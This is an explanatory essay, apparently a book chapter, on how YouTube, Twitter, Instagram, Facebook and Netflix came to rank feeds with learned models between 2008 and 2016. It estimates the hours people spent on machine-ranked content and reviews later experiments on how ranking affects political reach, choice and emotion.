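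YouTube used two networks because it had only tens of milliseconds to choose from millions of videos. The first network cut the collection to a few hundred candidates, and the second examined those more closely. YouTube could also add candidates from other sources, including older methods.

The first network treats the choice as a classification problem, in which every video is a possible answer to the question of what the user will watch next. It gives each video a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and computes a list of the same length for the user. The user's list comes from the embeddings of recently watched videos, averaged together, along with recent search words, location, device, age and gender. The predicted probability that the next video is video i is

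P(i) = e^(vᵢ·u) ÷ (sum of e^(vⱼ·u) over all videos j)

Here u is the user's list and vᵢ is the video's. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, as matrix factorisation does with its factors. Suppose each list has only two numbers and Ana's is (2, 1).

| Video | Embedding | v·u | e^(v·u) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread lesson | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 67% |
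| Football highlights | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 24% |
| News clip | (−1, 2) | 0 | 1.00 | 9% |

If Ana then watches the football, training changes the weights and embeddings so that football gets a higher probability next time. Comparing the right answer with every other video after each example would take too long, so the program compares it with a few thousand randomly drawn wrong ones, which makes training more than 100 times faster. When Ana opens the site, the software only has to find the videos with the highest v·u and doesn't need to calculate probabilities.

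The engineers made several decisions because accurate predictions of what people will watch don't always make useful recommendations. Someone who has just searched for Taylor Swift, for example, will probably watch one of the search results next. A model given that search would therefore fill the home page with the same results, but such recommendations performed very badly when YouTube tried them. Covington and colleagues therefore withheld the order of a user's searches from the model. They also trained it on everything people watched, including videos embedded on other websites. A model trained only on views that came from its own recommendations would have kept promoting the same videos, making it hard for new ones to appear.

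The model also tended to underestimate new videos, because its training records covered several weeks and it predicted a video's average popularity over that time. If a clip came out in the last of four equally busy weeks and got 4% of that week's views, its average over the whole period was only 1%. The engineers gave the model the age of each training example, so it could learn that the clip's popularity was recent. They set the age to zero when making live recommendations.

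### Expected minutes from a formula for clicks

The second network ranks the candidates by expected watch time, in keeping with YouTube's 2012 decision. It uses hundreds of features, according to *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*, a summary on the computer science blog The Morning Paper. The most important features describe the user's past actions on the same video or similar ones. Engineers still spent considerable effort preparing the features, particularly those that represent a sequence of actions.

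The network estimates minutes watched by using *logistic regression*, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, in an unusual way. Logistic regression estimates the *odds* of an outcome. The odds of a click are the number of showings with a click divided by the number without one. If YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and gets 50 clicks, the odds are 50 ÷ 950, or about 0.05.

YouTube changed how much each example counted in training. A showing without a click counted once, and a showing with a click counted in proportion to the time the user spent watching. If those 50 viewers watched for 300 minutes in all, training treats them as 300 clicks instead of 50:

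learned odds = 300 ÷ 950 ≈ 0.32

The true average is 300 ÷ 1,000, or 0.30 minutes per showing. The two numbers are close because most showings do not lead to a click, so the 950 showings without one are nearly all of the 1,000. In general, for N showings with k clicks and T minutes watched,

odds = T ÷ (N − k) = (T ÷ N) × 1 ÷ (1 − k ÷ N)

T ÷ N is the average watch time per showing, and k ÷ N is the click rate, p. The learned odds are therefore too high by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − p). This equals 1 + p + p² + …, which is close to 1 when p is small. At a click rate of 5%, it is about 1.05.

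The same reasoning applies to individual predictions. In logistic regression, the network's output is the logarithm of the odds, so YouTube raises e to that power and uses the result as the expected watch time, without needing a separate model of viewing length.

*Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a blog post that works through the derivation, also shows that the method overestimates watch time when the click rate is high. In a simulation with a click rate of 50%, the model estimated 12.6 minutes when the true average was 6.3. The estimate is too high by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − click rate), which is 2 in this case.

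This error is larger for videos with higher click rates, so it can change the order of the videos, whereas doubling every estimate would not. Here are three invented videos, each shown 1,000 times.

| Clicks | Minutes watched | True average | Learned odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 350 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 300 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 250 | 300 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The last video ranks highest, although people watched the first one for longer. The published method therefore still slightly favors clicks, which YouTube had tried to move away from in 2012. The effect is small at the low click rates typical of recommendations. At a 1% click rate, the estimate is only about 1% too high.

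### What larger networks added

Covington and colleagues tested several sizes of the first network on records held back from training. The simplest had no hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) and did about as well as the matrix factorisation that the network was meant to replace. The next had one hidden layer of 256 units. They kept adding a wider layer in front until the largest network had four, with 2,048, 1,024, 512 and 256 units. Every version used an embedding of 256 numbers for each of a million videos and a million search terms, and took in up to 50 recent views and 50 recent searches per user.

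Precision, the share of recommended videos that people in the records went on to watch, rose as the engineers added layers and gave the network more kinds of information about the user. They stopped adding layers when the gains shrank and training became difficult. The second network also improved when it was made wider and deeper, and it predicted watch time better than the linear and tree-based methods YouTube had used before.

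The result for the network without hidden layers suggests that the improvement came from the layers and the additional information rather than from treating recommendation as classification. But the comparison used old records, so it has the same limit as YouTube's 2008 test of random walks. Covington and colleagues warned that live experiments did not always agree with results from records, and they relied on A/B tests for the final decision.

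### YouTube's opening screen

On 26 April 2016 YouTube redesigned the Home screen, which everyone saw on opening its phone app, with large pictures and recommendations from the new neural networks. *A new mobile design for your Home*, the company's announcement (Marquardt and Beaupré, 2016), said that Home recommended hundreds of millions of different videos a day, in 76 languages. People who had tried the new design spent more time on recent videos and on videos from channels they subscribed to.

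YouTube's mobile app had shown recommendations on its Home tab for at least nine months. *Say hello to the redesigned YouTube mobile app* (Darby and Amarilio, 2015) had introduced a Home tab with suggestions based on the user's viewing history, and a separate Subscriptions tab for the latest videos from chosen channels. More than half of YouTube views were already on mobile devices.

YouTube's 2016 redesign replaced the app's groups of suggestions, which had labels such as "Watch again", with a single ranked list, according to Business Insider's *YouTube redesigned its app to better 'understand' you*. Users could see many options on the earlier screen without much scrolling. The new one showed fewer videos at a time, so the first few recommendations had to be good, and videos further down were less likely to be seen. People in the company's tests spent more time watching with the new list.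 Since YouTube changed the layout and the recommendations together, the increase cannot be credited to the neural networks alone.

### Twitter picks about a dozen posts

Twitter's users followed accounts partly to find out what was happening at that moment, and many objected as soon as they heard that the company might reorder posts in the timeline, its name for the feed. The hashtag #RIPTwitter spread in early February 2016. On 6 February, Jack Dorsey, Twitter's chief executive, replied, "We never planned to reorder timelines next week" (Okyle, 2016). The following week Twitter announced a ranked timeline that users could choose to turn on.

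Twitter said that people who followed hundreds or thousands of accounts could feel they had missed important posts, but it didn't say how many they missed. When users returned after some time away, the software would put the posts they were most likely to care about at the top, newest first. The rest followed, also newest first, and users could refresh the page to get the live timeline.

Twitter's algorithmic timeline was a much smaller change than the protests suggested. Saudi Gazette's *What you need to know about Twitter's algorithmic timeline* reports that the software moved about a dozen posts on average, with no fixed limit. A user who read 100 posts in a visit would still see about 88 of them in time order. The feature resembled "While you were away", a box of missed posts that Twitter had introduced a year earlier, but Twitter no longer marked the selected posts as different.

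Twitter also had commercial reasons. It was growing slowly, and advertisers had complained that their posts got lost in the chronological timeline, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *To keep the network growing, Twitter revamps people's timelines*. Twitter said in its announcement that people who used the new feature posted and reposted more. That comparison is weak if those people had volunteered to try it, because keen users, who post more anyway, are more likely to do so.

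The new order caused trouble for Transport for London, which posted about delays as they happened. Fortune (2016) reports that the agency planned to send fewer minor alerts because passengers might now see them out of sequence. The agency later deleted the post announcing this. An old warning about a delayed train can be worse than none, even for a reader who has often clicked on such warnings. If Transport for London had cut its alerts, users who kept the chronological timeline would have lost them too.

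Around 15 March 2016, Twitter began turning on the ranked timeline for everyone, according to The Next Web's *Twitter is now turning on its new algorithmic timeline for everyone* (2016). People could switch it off in the settings, and Social Media Today (2016) collected posts from users telling each other how. The astronomer Phil Plait called the change a "terrible idea", but Morris (2016), in *Twitter's Feed is No Longer Live*, found the general reaction fairly mild.

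In April, Dorsey said that people loved the new timeline and that fewer than 2% had opted out (International Business Times, 2016). The Register's *Honestly though, Twitter can't do anything right* (2016) joked that only 2% could work out how to do so. The low opt-out rate fits either explanation, but many people may also have never noticed a dozen rearranged posts, or disliked the change too little to turn it off.

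In its July letter to shareholders, Twitter (2016) attributed that quarter's user growth to a more relevant timeline, better notifications, marketing and organic growth, but did not separate their effects. Twitter had kept a randomly chosen holdout group on the chronological timeline, which later made possible a sounder comparison with the ranked timeline.

### Instagram reorders everything

Instagram went further on 15 March 2016, when its *See Posts you Care About First in your Feed* (2016) announced that the service would reorder the whole feed. Each post's position would depend on how likely the user was to be interested in it, the user's relationship with the person posting, and how recent the post was. Instagram had 400 million monthly users, who shared an average of 80 million photos a day, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Instagram wants to change your news feed*.

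Instagram said it stopped ordering feeds chronologically because people missed 70% of the posts in their feeds on average. Kevin Systrom, its co-founder and chief executive, said in an interview quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *The age of the Instagram algorithm is here* that he wanted the 30% they saw to be "the best 30 percent possible". Instagram promised that every post would still be in the feed.

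As on Facebook, ranking Instagram's feed changes which posts people see only if they stop scrolling before the end. Suppose the accounts Ana follows publish 100 posts a day and she stops after 30. If the ranking ignored time, about 9 of the 30 posts she saw would also be among the newest 30, which make up 30% of the day's posts. The other 21 would replace newer posts that she would have seen in a chronological feed. The actual number replaced was probably lower, since Instagram gave some weight to recency.

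Some users threatened to deactivate their accounts. In late March, many posted asking their followers to turn on notifications, so that they would be alerted to new posts regardless of ranking. Instagram replied on 28 March that nothing was changing yet and that it would tell people when the new order rolled out broadly (quoted in Millennial Eye, 2016).

Instagram had introduced the ranked feed to all users by 7 June, Owen (2016) reported. According to iPhone in Canada's *You Will Now See the Instagram Moments You Care About First*, the company said that people who had tried the new order liked more photos and commented more. A ranking system can easily increase these kinds of behaviour, and Instagram gave no numbers. Fortune (2018) reports that Instagram partly reversed the change in 2018, making newer posts more likely to appear at the top and testing a button for choosing when to refresh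 the feed, after users complained about losing their place.

Neither Twitter nor Instagram said in its announcement whether a learned model chose the posts. Instagram's mention of how likely users were to be interested in a post suggests that one did, but it is as ambiguous as Facebook's similar wording in 2009.

### What was still in time order at the end of 2016

Facebook had ranked its default feed since October 2009. The other three services differed in how much they left alone.

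| Service | Selected or ordered by software | Still in time order |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Home screen, recommended list beside each video | Subscriptions tab |
| Twitter | About a dozen posts at the top after an absence | The rest of the timeline, and all of it for those who opted out |
| Instagram | The whole main feed | Nothing in the main feed |

Someone who used all of these services could therefore spend an evening almost entirely in ranked feeds or mostly outside them, depending on which services they chose. Twitter is the one most often misclassified. After March 2016, an algorithm chose the posts at the very top, which people were most likely to read, but many other posts appeared in the same order as before, so it would be wrong to count either all or none of the reading on Twitter as machine-ranked.

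Outside the feeds, messages from friends still mostly appeared in the order they arrived, and editors still arranged many newspapers' front pages. But Ana's sister might have found a video through a recommendation before sending it to Ana in a message.

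## How much viewing and reading time was machine-ranked in 2008, 2012 and 2016

The companies published enough figures for a rough estimate of how many hours a day people around the world spent on items that a learned model had selected or ordered. For each service, the calculation is

machine-ranked hours = daily users × hours per user × share of that time spent on machine-ranked items

YouTube and Netflix published their total hours, so those totals replace the first two terms of the estimate. The machine-ranked share is harder to find and has to be guessed for some services, so each year gets a low and a high value. The estimate is for an average day of the year. It leaves out search results because the user has already named a subject, although learned models ordered many of those too. It also leaves out Twitter, where software moved only about a dozen posts.

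### YouTube

YouTube viewers watched 3 billion hours a month in May 2012 (about 100 million a day) and 4 billion a month by January 2013 (about 130 million a day), according to Tubefilter's *The World Now Watches 4 Billion Hours of YouTube Per Month* (2013). *People Are Watching 100 Million Hours of YouTube Daily on Their TVs* (Price, 2017) also gives 100 million hours a day for 2012.

YouTube's *Holy Nyans! 60 hours per minute and 4 billion views a day* (January 2012) gives a view count that can be used to check the 100 million hours a day YouTube reported. Together, the two figures imply an average view of a minute and a half, which is believable for a site where people often clicked on the wrong video and left. The four-minute average that AdWeek reported for May 2012 does not fit. Even after views fell 20% that March, four minutes per view would have come to more than 210 million hours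 a day, over twice what YouTube reported.

Business Insider reported that people watched more than 300 million hours of YouTube a day in December 2014, citing the New York Times, and more than 500 million in mid-2015, citing an unnamed source. In March 2016 YouTube put the figure at "hundreds of millions" and the growth in watch time at 60% a year. Goodrow announced in *You know what's cool?* that YouTube had reached a billion hours a day in 2016, but did not name the month. Growth of 60% on 500 million gives 800 million by mid-2016, so a fair range for the year is 800 million to a billion.

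The best-known figure for the share comes from Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, who said at a trade show in January 2018 that recommendations drove more than 70% of viewing hours. CNET's *YouTube's AI is the puppet master over most of what you watch* (2018) initially misreported the figure and later corrected it, while CBS News' *CES* (2018) still has 75%. Mohan told Cheddar that machine learning produced all these recommendations, and that people had used YouTube as a search engine in its early days.

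A share from 2018 is too late to use for any of the three years. For 2016, 50% to 70% seems reasonable, because the new neural networks were in use by then and YouTube's Home screen consisted of recommendations. The range for 2012 has to be lower and wider, because search had still been the largest source of views two years earlier and it is unclear how many of the recommendations were learned. A former Google manager, quoted in MarTech's *YouTube viewers now consuming 1B hours of video content a day*, said that before the 2012 change the recommendations mostly followed what other people had clicked on next. Goodrow says a learned model was maximising clicks in 2011. A range of 20% to 50% allows for either account.

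YouTube's machine-ranked time then comes to between 20 and 65 million hours a day in 2012, and between 400 and 700 million in 2016.

### Facebook and Instagram

IBTimes UK's *Facebook* reported that in April 2016 Mark Zuckerberg said people spent an average of more than 50 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger combined. The South China Morning Post pointed out that this figure was worldwide, while the 40 minutes he had given two years earlier covered only Facebook use in the United States. Hypebot's *Facebook Owns 50 Minutes Of Your Fans Day, Every Day* (2016) treated the difference as growth.

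Facebook had over a billion daily users in April 2016, according to Fortune (2016). At 50 minutes each, a billion users would spend about 830 million hours a day. That total includes unranked messaging and time on Instagram, which kept its feed in chronological order until about June.

Instagram's users averaged 21 minutes a day in 2014, according to an earnings call transcribed by Insider Monkey, and by 2016 the service had 400 million monthly users. At 21 minutes each, they would have spent 88 million hours a day on Instagram if 63% of them used it daily, which was Facebook's own rate in 2014 according to The Singju Post, or 140 million hours if all of them did.

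Subtracting the lower figure leaves about 740 million hours, or 45 minutes per person, for Facebook and Messenger. Facebook did not report Messenger time separately. If people spent five of those minutes on Messenger, they spent 40 on Facebook itself, which serves as the high value. The low value is 20 minutes, which analysts at the investment bank Needham estimated in 2015 for Facebook alone.

The inputs for 2012 are poorer. Will Video for Food's *YouTube Statistics for 2012* puts Facebook at about 800 million users. If 63% of them visited daily, Facebook had about 500 million daily users, and an estimate of 600 million allows for growth during the year. The Next Web (2014) cites an earlier statement by Facebook that users spent about 17 minutes a day on the service. The high value of 25 minutes comes from the 2014 figures. Hypebot's *Facebook By The Numbers* (2014) reports that 18% of daily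 users were in the United States and Canada. If they spent 40 minutes a day and everyone else spent 20, the world average was about 24.

People also use Facebook to look at profiles, talk in groups and play games. The share of time they gave to the feed is the weakest number in the whole estimate, and 40% to 80% is an assumption. With it, the range is

2012: 500 million × 17 minutes × 40% ≈ 57 million hours, up to 600 million × 25 minutes × 80% = 200 million hours

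2016: 1 billion × 20 minutes × 40% ≈ 133 million hours, up to 1 billion × 40 minutes × 80% ≈ 533 million hours

The low value for 2016 is probably an underestimate. In January of that year, Facebook said its users watched 100 million hours of video a day, according to MediaPost. If they watched most of it in the feed, video would have filled about three-quarters of the 133 million hours and left little time for photos, links and friends' news.

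Instagram ranked its feed for the last seven months of 2016. Under the same assumption about the feed, people spent an estimated 21 to 65 million hours a day viewing machine-ranked posts there, averaged over the whole year.

A former engineer who worked on YouTube's recommendations in 2010 and 2011 published larger estimates nearly a decade later. In WIRED's *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop*, he put recommended viewing on YouTube at 700 million hours a day and viewing driven by Facebook's feed at 950 million. The first figure is 70% of a billion hours. The second would require 1.14 billion people to spend 50 minutes a day in the feed alone, which is hard to accept for 2016, though Facebook had more users by the time he wrote.

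### Netflix, and the little there was in 2008

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote in *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015) that the recommender "influences choice for about 80% of hours streamed at Netflix", and that the other 20% came from search. Aridor and colleagues gave the same 80% figure for 2026 but cited the 2015 paper, so both figures come from a single measurement by Netflix.

Netflix's 80% and 20% shares add up to all viewing, so Netflix must have counted people who came back for the sixth episode of a series they had already chosen. They would usually find it in the Continue Watching row, which a model also ordered. Zielnicki and colleagues do not treat that row as a recommendation. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also reported that members found two of every three hours on the home page, but that page includes the same row. A low estimate of 50% partly accounts for the row's inclusion.

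Netflix's members watched 116 million hours a day in January 2016, MediaPost reports, and 50 to 80 percent of that, or 58 to 93 million hours, was machine-ranked. The only figure available for estimating 2012 is a later one. Northeastern University's *The science behind your Netflix recommendations* gives more than 2 billion hours a month, about 67 million a day, when Netflix had 57 million members. Assuming that members watched a third to a half as much in 2012, and that the same share was machine-ranked, gives 11 to 27 million machine-ranked hours a day. Until 2015, engineers' rules decided where each kind of row went on the page, but learned models filled many of the rows.

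Very little viewing or reading was machine-ranked in 2008. Facebook's engineers set the feed's weights by hand. YouTube had 100 million views a day in July 2006 and 4 billion in January 2012. Growth at a steady rate would put the figure near 400 million in 2008, or about 10 million hours a day if each view lasted a minute and a half. YouTube chose recommendations by counting the viewers that videos had in common. A strict definition of machine ranking excludes this method, but a loose one might count 30% of YouTube's hours.

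Yahoo's front page had a learned model by the end of 2008. If the page received 300 million visits a day and the average visitor spent 30 seconds on the stories the model chose, that makes 2.5 million hours a day. This estimate is probably too high, because many visitors had come for their email. For Netflix, which was predicting ratings for people who mostly rented DVDs by post, our guess is 1 to 5 million hours a day.

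| Machine-ranked time, million hours a day | 2008 | 2012 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 0–3 | 20–65 | 400–700 |
| Facebook | 0 | 57–200 | 133–533 |
| Instagram | – | 0 | 21–65 |
| Netflix | 1–5 | 11–27 | 58–93 |
| Yahoo's front page | 0–2.5 | not estimated | not estimated |
| Total | 1–10.5 | 88–292 | 612–1,391 |

The totals underestimate the worldwide figures because they cover only a few services. The ranges are also wider than they need to be, since the inputs are unlikely to all be at their lowest or highest values at once. Even so, the ranges for the three years don't overlap. The lowest total for 2012 is about eight times the highest for 2008, and the lowest for 2016 is about twice the highest for 2012.

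Facebook probably accounted for most machine-ranked time in 2012. YouTube had probably overtaken it by 2016, as YouTube's total viewing had grown eight- to tenfold and recommendations accounted for a larger share of it. None of the figures separates news from holiday photos or music videos, so they do not measure how much news people read through ranked feeds.

### Compared with television

YouTube's billion hours a day was a worldwide total, but the ratings company Nielsen's figure of 1.25 billion hours of television a day covered only the United States, which had less than a twentieth of the world's people. When YouTube announced its total, Fortune (2017) and others compared the two figures, which made YouTube appear to be about to overtake television.

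People worldwide watched 23 billion hours of television a day in 2010 and about 22 billion around 2018, according to MediaPost, which credits the figures to the advertising agency Zenith and the Wall Street Journal. Machine-ranked time on the services in the table was therefore equal to about 1% or less of television time in 2012 and between 3% and 6% in 2016.

The proportion was higher in the United States. YouTube reported in 2016 that 80% of its views came from outside the country. If Americans' views were of average length, Americans watched 160 to 200 million hours a day, 80 to 140 million of them machine-ranked. Facebook had about 150 million daily users in the United States and Canada in 2014. At 40 minutes each, they spent 100 million hours a day on the service, perhaps 40 to 80 million of them in the feed. Together the two services had 120 to 220 million machine-ranked hours a day,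 or 10% to 18% of Nielsen's figure. This estimate mixes two years and includes Canadian Facebook users, but both it and Nielsen's figure roughly cover the United States.

The New York Times' *Facebook Has 50 Minutes of Your Time Each Day. It Wants More* (2016) compared Facebook's average of 50 minutes a day with government survey averages of 2.8 hours for television and films and 19 minutes for reading. These averages are not directly comparable, because the survey includes people who never read, while Facebook's figure leaves out people who never use Facebook. Spread over all 355 million or so inhabitants of the two countries, the 100 million hours come to 17 minutes a day each. By 2014, North Americans were therefore spending about as long on Facebook as Americans spent reading for leisure, though only part of the Facebook time was in the feed, and people spent much of their feed time on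 pictures.

### Hours people would have spent anyway

A machine-ranked hour counts in full even if the viewer would have found the same video without the ranking. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) tried to estimate how much of Amazon's recommendation traffic would have occurred without the recommendations.

Suppose Ana looks at a pair of winter gloves on Amazon, notices a hat listed beside them and clicks on it. If she needed a hat anyway and would have searched for one a minute later, Sharma and colleagues call her click a *convenience click*. A *causal click* takes her to a product she would not otherwise have looked at. Amazon's logs record both kinds of click the same way, and a system that recommends products people already tend to buy together will produce many convenience clicks.

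The study covered 2.1 million people who had installed a Microsoft toolbar and agreed to share their browsing history. They made 23.4 million visits to Amazon's product pages between September 2013 and May 2014. Recommendations led to about 30% of the visits. The share was over half for shoes and clothing. The overall share dipped to about 25% before Christmas, perhaps because people were shopping for particular gifts.

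To separate the two kinds of click, Sharma and colleagues looked for days when visits to one product jumped to at least five times their usual level but direct visits to the products recommended beside it did not. For instance, an author's television appearance might send people to his new book. If searches for his older books do not rise as well, the extra visitors had no particular wish to see those, and any extra clicks on them must come from the recommendations.

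In an invented example with rates close to the ones they found, a book normally gets 100 visits, which lead to 12 clicks on the books recommended beside it. On the day after the broadcast it gets 1,000 visits and 39 such clicks. The 900 extra visits brought 27 extra clicks, a causal rate of 3%. Applied to a normal day, 3% of 100 visits is 3 clicks, so at most 3 of the usual 12 were causal:

causal share = (27 ÷ 900) × 100 ÷ 12 = 25%

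Across 4,314 such jumps, the result was also about 25%. Three-quarters of the clicks would probably have happened without the recommendations.

Sharma and colleagues regard the 25% as an upper bound. They in effect removed the recommendations from one product at a time, and if Amazon had removed them all, shoppers would have got used to searching harder. But some of their choices lower the estimate. Requiring steady demand for the recommended products favours products that few people want, which get few clicks. The sample also had too many e-books and popular items, and the lists were the same for every visitor, whereas personalised lists might do better or worse.

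If a quarter of the clicks were causal, recommendations caused about 8% of all visits to Amazon's product pages. In a randomised experiment from 2012, which the paper cites, a Latin American shopping site switched recommendations off for some of its 600,000 users for a month, and those who still had them viewed 5% to 9% more pages. The similar results give the Amazon estimate some support, but they could be a coincidence because the sites and methods were different.

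Applying the same discount to the totals in the table leaves 22 to 73 million hours a day in 2012 and about 150 to 350 million in 2016. These numbers only illustrate how far machine-ranked time can exceed the net effect of ranking, because nobody has shown that the discount for clicks in a shop also applies to hours of video.

This estimate may be too small for Netflix. In a simulation by Zielnicki and colleagues, engagement fell by 12% with a popularity list and by 4% with matrix factorisation, which is closer to what Netflix used in 2016. Switching from matrix factorisation to a popularity list would therefore reduce engagement by about 8%. If hours fell in proportion, the switch would have reduced Netflix viewing in 2016 by about 10 million hours a day, between a tenth and a sixth of its machine-ranked time. Zielnicki and colleagues think their estimates are probably too low, because members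 would come to trust worse recommendations less. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also credit years of work on personalisation with cutting monthly cancellations by several percentage points, an effect that a simulation of daily choices cannot capture.

YouTube's executives claimed much more for their recommendations. Mohan said in 2018 that the average viewing session on a phone lasted over an hour because of them. Will Video for Food gives an average session of 15 minutes in 2012, but that figure was not limited to phones, and YouTube had many more videos by 2018. Without a comparison group of users who had no recommendations, the difference is little evidence of what the recommendations did.

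The Amazon and Netflix figures also measure different things. Sharma and colleagues asked whether a shopper would have reached the same product, while the Netflix simulation tests whether a subscriber would have watched anything at all. A ranked feed could do badly on one measure and well on the other. Ana might spend 20 minutes on Instagram every evening whatever the order of the posts, so ranking doesn't increase her viewing time. But she can't search for a post she doesn't know about, so if she stops before the end of her feed, the order determines which posts she misses.

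## 2020 to 2026: experiments that switch ranking on and off

The large published experiments that switched ranking on or off for whole feeds used measurements from 2020 and 2023, so they tested later systems than the ones people used between 2012 and 2016. In March 2016, Twitter's software moved about a dozen posts to the top of the timeline. By 2023, Twitter had become X, its default feed also included posts from accounts the user did not follow, and many users had lived with ranked feeds for years. The results apply to the earlier period only by inference, which is safer for general findings, such as people's tendency to pick posts near the top, than for specific numbers.

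### Twitter's holdout group

Since 2016, Twitter had kept a random 1% of its users worldwide on a chronological timeline as a holdout group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) compared this group with a sample of 4% of the other users. Several of the researchers worked for Twitter.

They measured how much ranking changed the reach of a set of posts:

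amplification = (share of ranked users who saw any of the posts ÷ share of chronological users who did) − 1

A post counted as seen if at least half of it was on the screen for half a second. If 2% of users with chronological feeds and 5% of users with ranked feeds see a post from a member of parliament in a day, her amplification is 5 ÷ 2 − 1 = 1.5, or 150%.

The researchers applied this measure to 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, using posts from April to August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of all the major parties, and more than tripled it in some cases. In six of the seven countries, the largest mainstream right-wing party gained more than its left-wing counterpart. In Canada the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%, and in the United Kingdom the Conservatives gained 176% and Labour 112%. In Germany the difference was small enough to be due to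 chance.

Some of the increase for all parties may come from longer visits. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) cites randomised experiments at Twitter in which the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the site. People who scroll further see more posts of every kind, which would raise the figures for left and right alike, so longer visits do not readily explain the gap between parties.

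Huszár and colleagues no longer found the gap when they looked at politicians one at a time. Some politicians gained as much as 400% in reach and others lost reach, but their party did not predict who gained. Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each user once, however many of its politicians that user sees.

Suppose two parties have two politicians each. In the chronological timeline, each politician reaches a separate 10% of users, so each party reaches 20%. Ranking doubles every politician's reach to 20%. If it shows both of the first party's politicians to the same people, that party still reaches 20%, and its amplification is zero. If it shows the second party's politicians to separate groups, that party reaches 40%, and its amplification is 100%. Overlapping audiences can therefore produce a gap between parties even when no politician has an advantage. The study did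 not establish why the right gained more.

It also found little evidence that ranking favours political extremes. Far-left and far-right parties in Germany, France and Spain generally gained less from ranking than moderate parties in the same country. The differences were smaller for links to news sites and depended on who had classified the sites. Under one set of ratings, ranking amplified partisan sites more than centrist ones, and the partisan right slightly more than the partisan left. Under a second set, it amplified partisan-left sites much less than most other categories.

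Huszár and colleagues point out that the two groups influenced each other. People with chronological timelines still saw posts that accounts they followed had found in ranked timelines and reposted. This probably made the groups more alike and the measured differences too small. Twitter had also used comparisons between the groups to improve its ranking, so the ranking measured in 2020 was not the one Twitter had launched. The holdout group began in 2016, but these figures do not show how much its timeline differed from ranked timelines that year.

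### The same posts in a different order

Reach depends on which posts a feed selects and where it puts them. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), Chan, Saha and colleagues kept the selection fixed and varied only the order. They showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's page of trending posts. Each screenshot contained ten posts, and the participant had two minutes to choose one to three to read more about.

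Different participants saw the same ten posts in different positions. The researchers made ten versions of the list by repeatedly moving the last post to the top, so each post kept almost the same neighbours. Shuffling the posts freely would have allowed more than 3.6 million orders, and an appealing post might have drawn attention away from a different neighbour in each.

Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that a participant would choose it by about 40%. The share of participants choosing it falls by less than that. For example, if 30 participants in 100 choose a post at the top, the odds are 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43. Cutting those odds by 40% gives 0.26, or about 20 participants in 100.

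Participants rarely named position as a reason for their choices. Placing a post higher drew attention to it, but participants' ratings of relevance, trustworthiness and quality did not differ significantly with position. In the search experiments of 2015, biased results did shift voters' preferences. However, trending posts, unlike search results, are not presented as answers to a question.

Showing or hiding the number of votes and comments made no significant difference, whereas download counts had strongly affected which songs people chose in Salganik's music experiment. Chan and colleagues suggest that the numbers did little to help people distinguish between posts that were all near the top of the page. Position could matter more in a real feed than in this experiment, because users may leave before they reach the tenth post, or less, because they don't have to choose anything.

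### What ranking selects and what users want

Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users whether they wanted the posts the ranking chose for them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten posts in each person's ranked timeline, and the researchers separately obtained the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts, shown in random order.

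Both lists belonged to the same person, so the comparison controlled for whom that person had chosen to follow. Earlier studies had often found that emotional posts received more likes and reposts, but could not show whether ranking had spread those posts or users had chosen to follow emotional people.

The ranked posts were more emotional, more partisan and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents, and readers felt worse about those opponents after reading them. Readers also reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked posts to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because companies keep the versions of their ranking that bring users back.

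Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking selected over those in the chronological timeline. The researchers then built a third list from the posts that each person had said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that matched the reader's existing political views.

The survey recorded reactions to single posts. Reading an insult may make someone feel worse about the other party for only a few hours, so the study does not show a lasting change in attitudes.

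Software trained on people's behaviour selects posts they don't want, possibly because people reply to posts they dislike. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, investigated this among 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. The lead researcher, Ziv Epstein, is not the Epstein who studied search results. Participants rated the importance of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and protecting nature. The researchers used a language model to identify the values that posts expressed, then worked out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the ranked feed.

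The ranked feed favoured posts about tradition, security and following rules, and gave less weight to posts about caring for others and protecting nature. The researchers used a rank correlation to measure how well this matched what users cared about. It is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, −1 if one list reverses the other, and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
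|---|---|---|
| Values that the ranked feed favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

For both parties together, the correlation was 0.30 for posts from followed accounts and −0.15 for the values that ranking favoured. People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but ranking favoured the posts that fitted those values less well. In a second study, the correlation for ranking was 0.04 among Republicans and stayed negative among Democrats, at −0.20.

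The researchers suspect a feedback loop. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Ana has a 2% chance of replying to a politician who infuriates her and a 30% chance of liking her sister's photo, the politician's post scores 0.02 × 27 = 0.54 and the photo scores 0.30. She sees the politician first and sends an angry reply, which raises the model's estimate of how likely she is to reply to similar posts.

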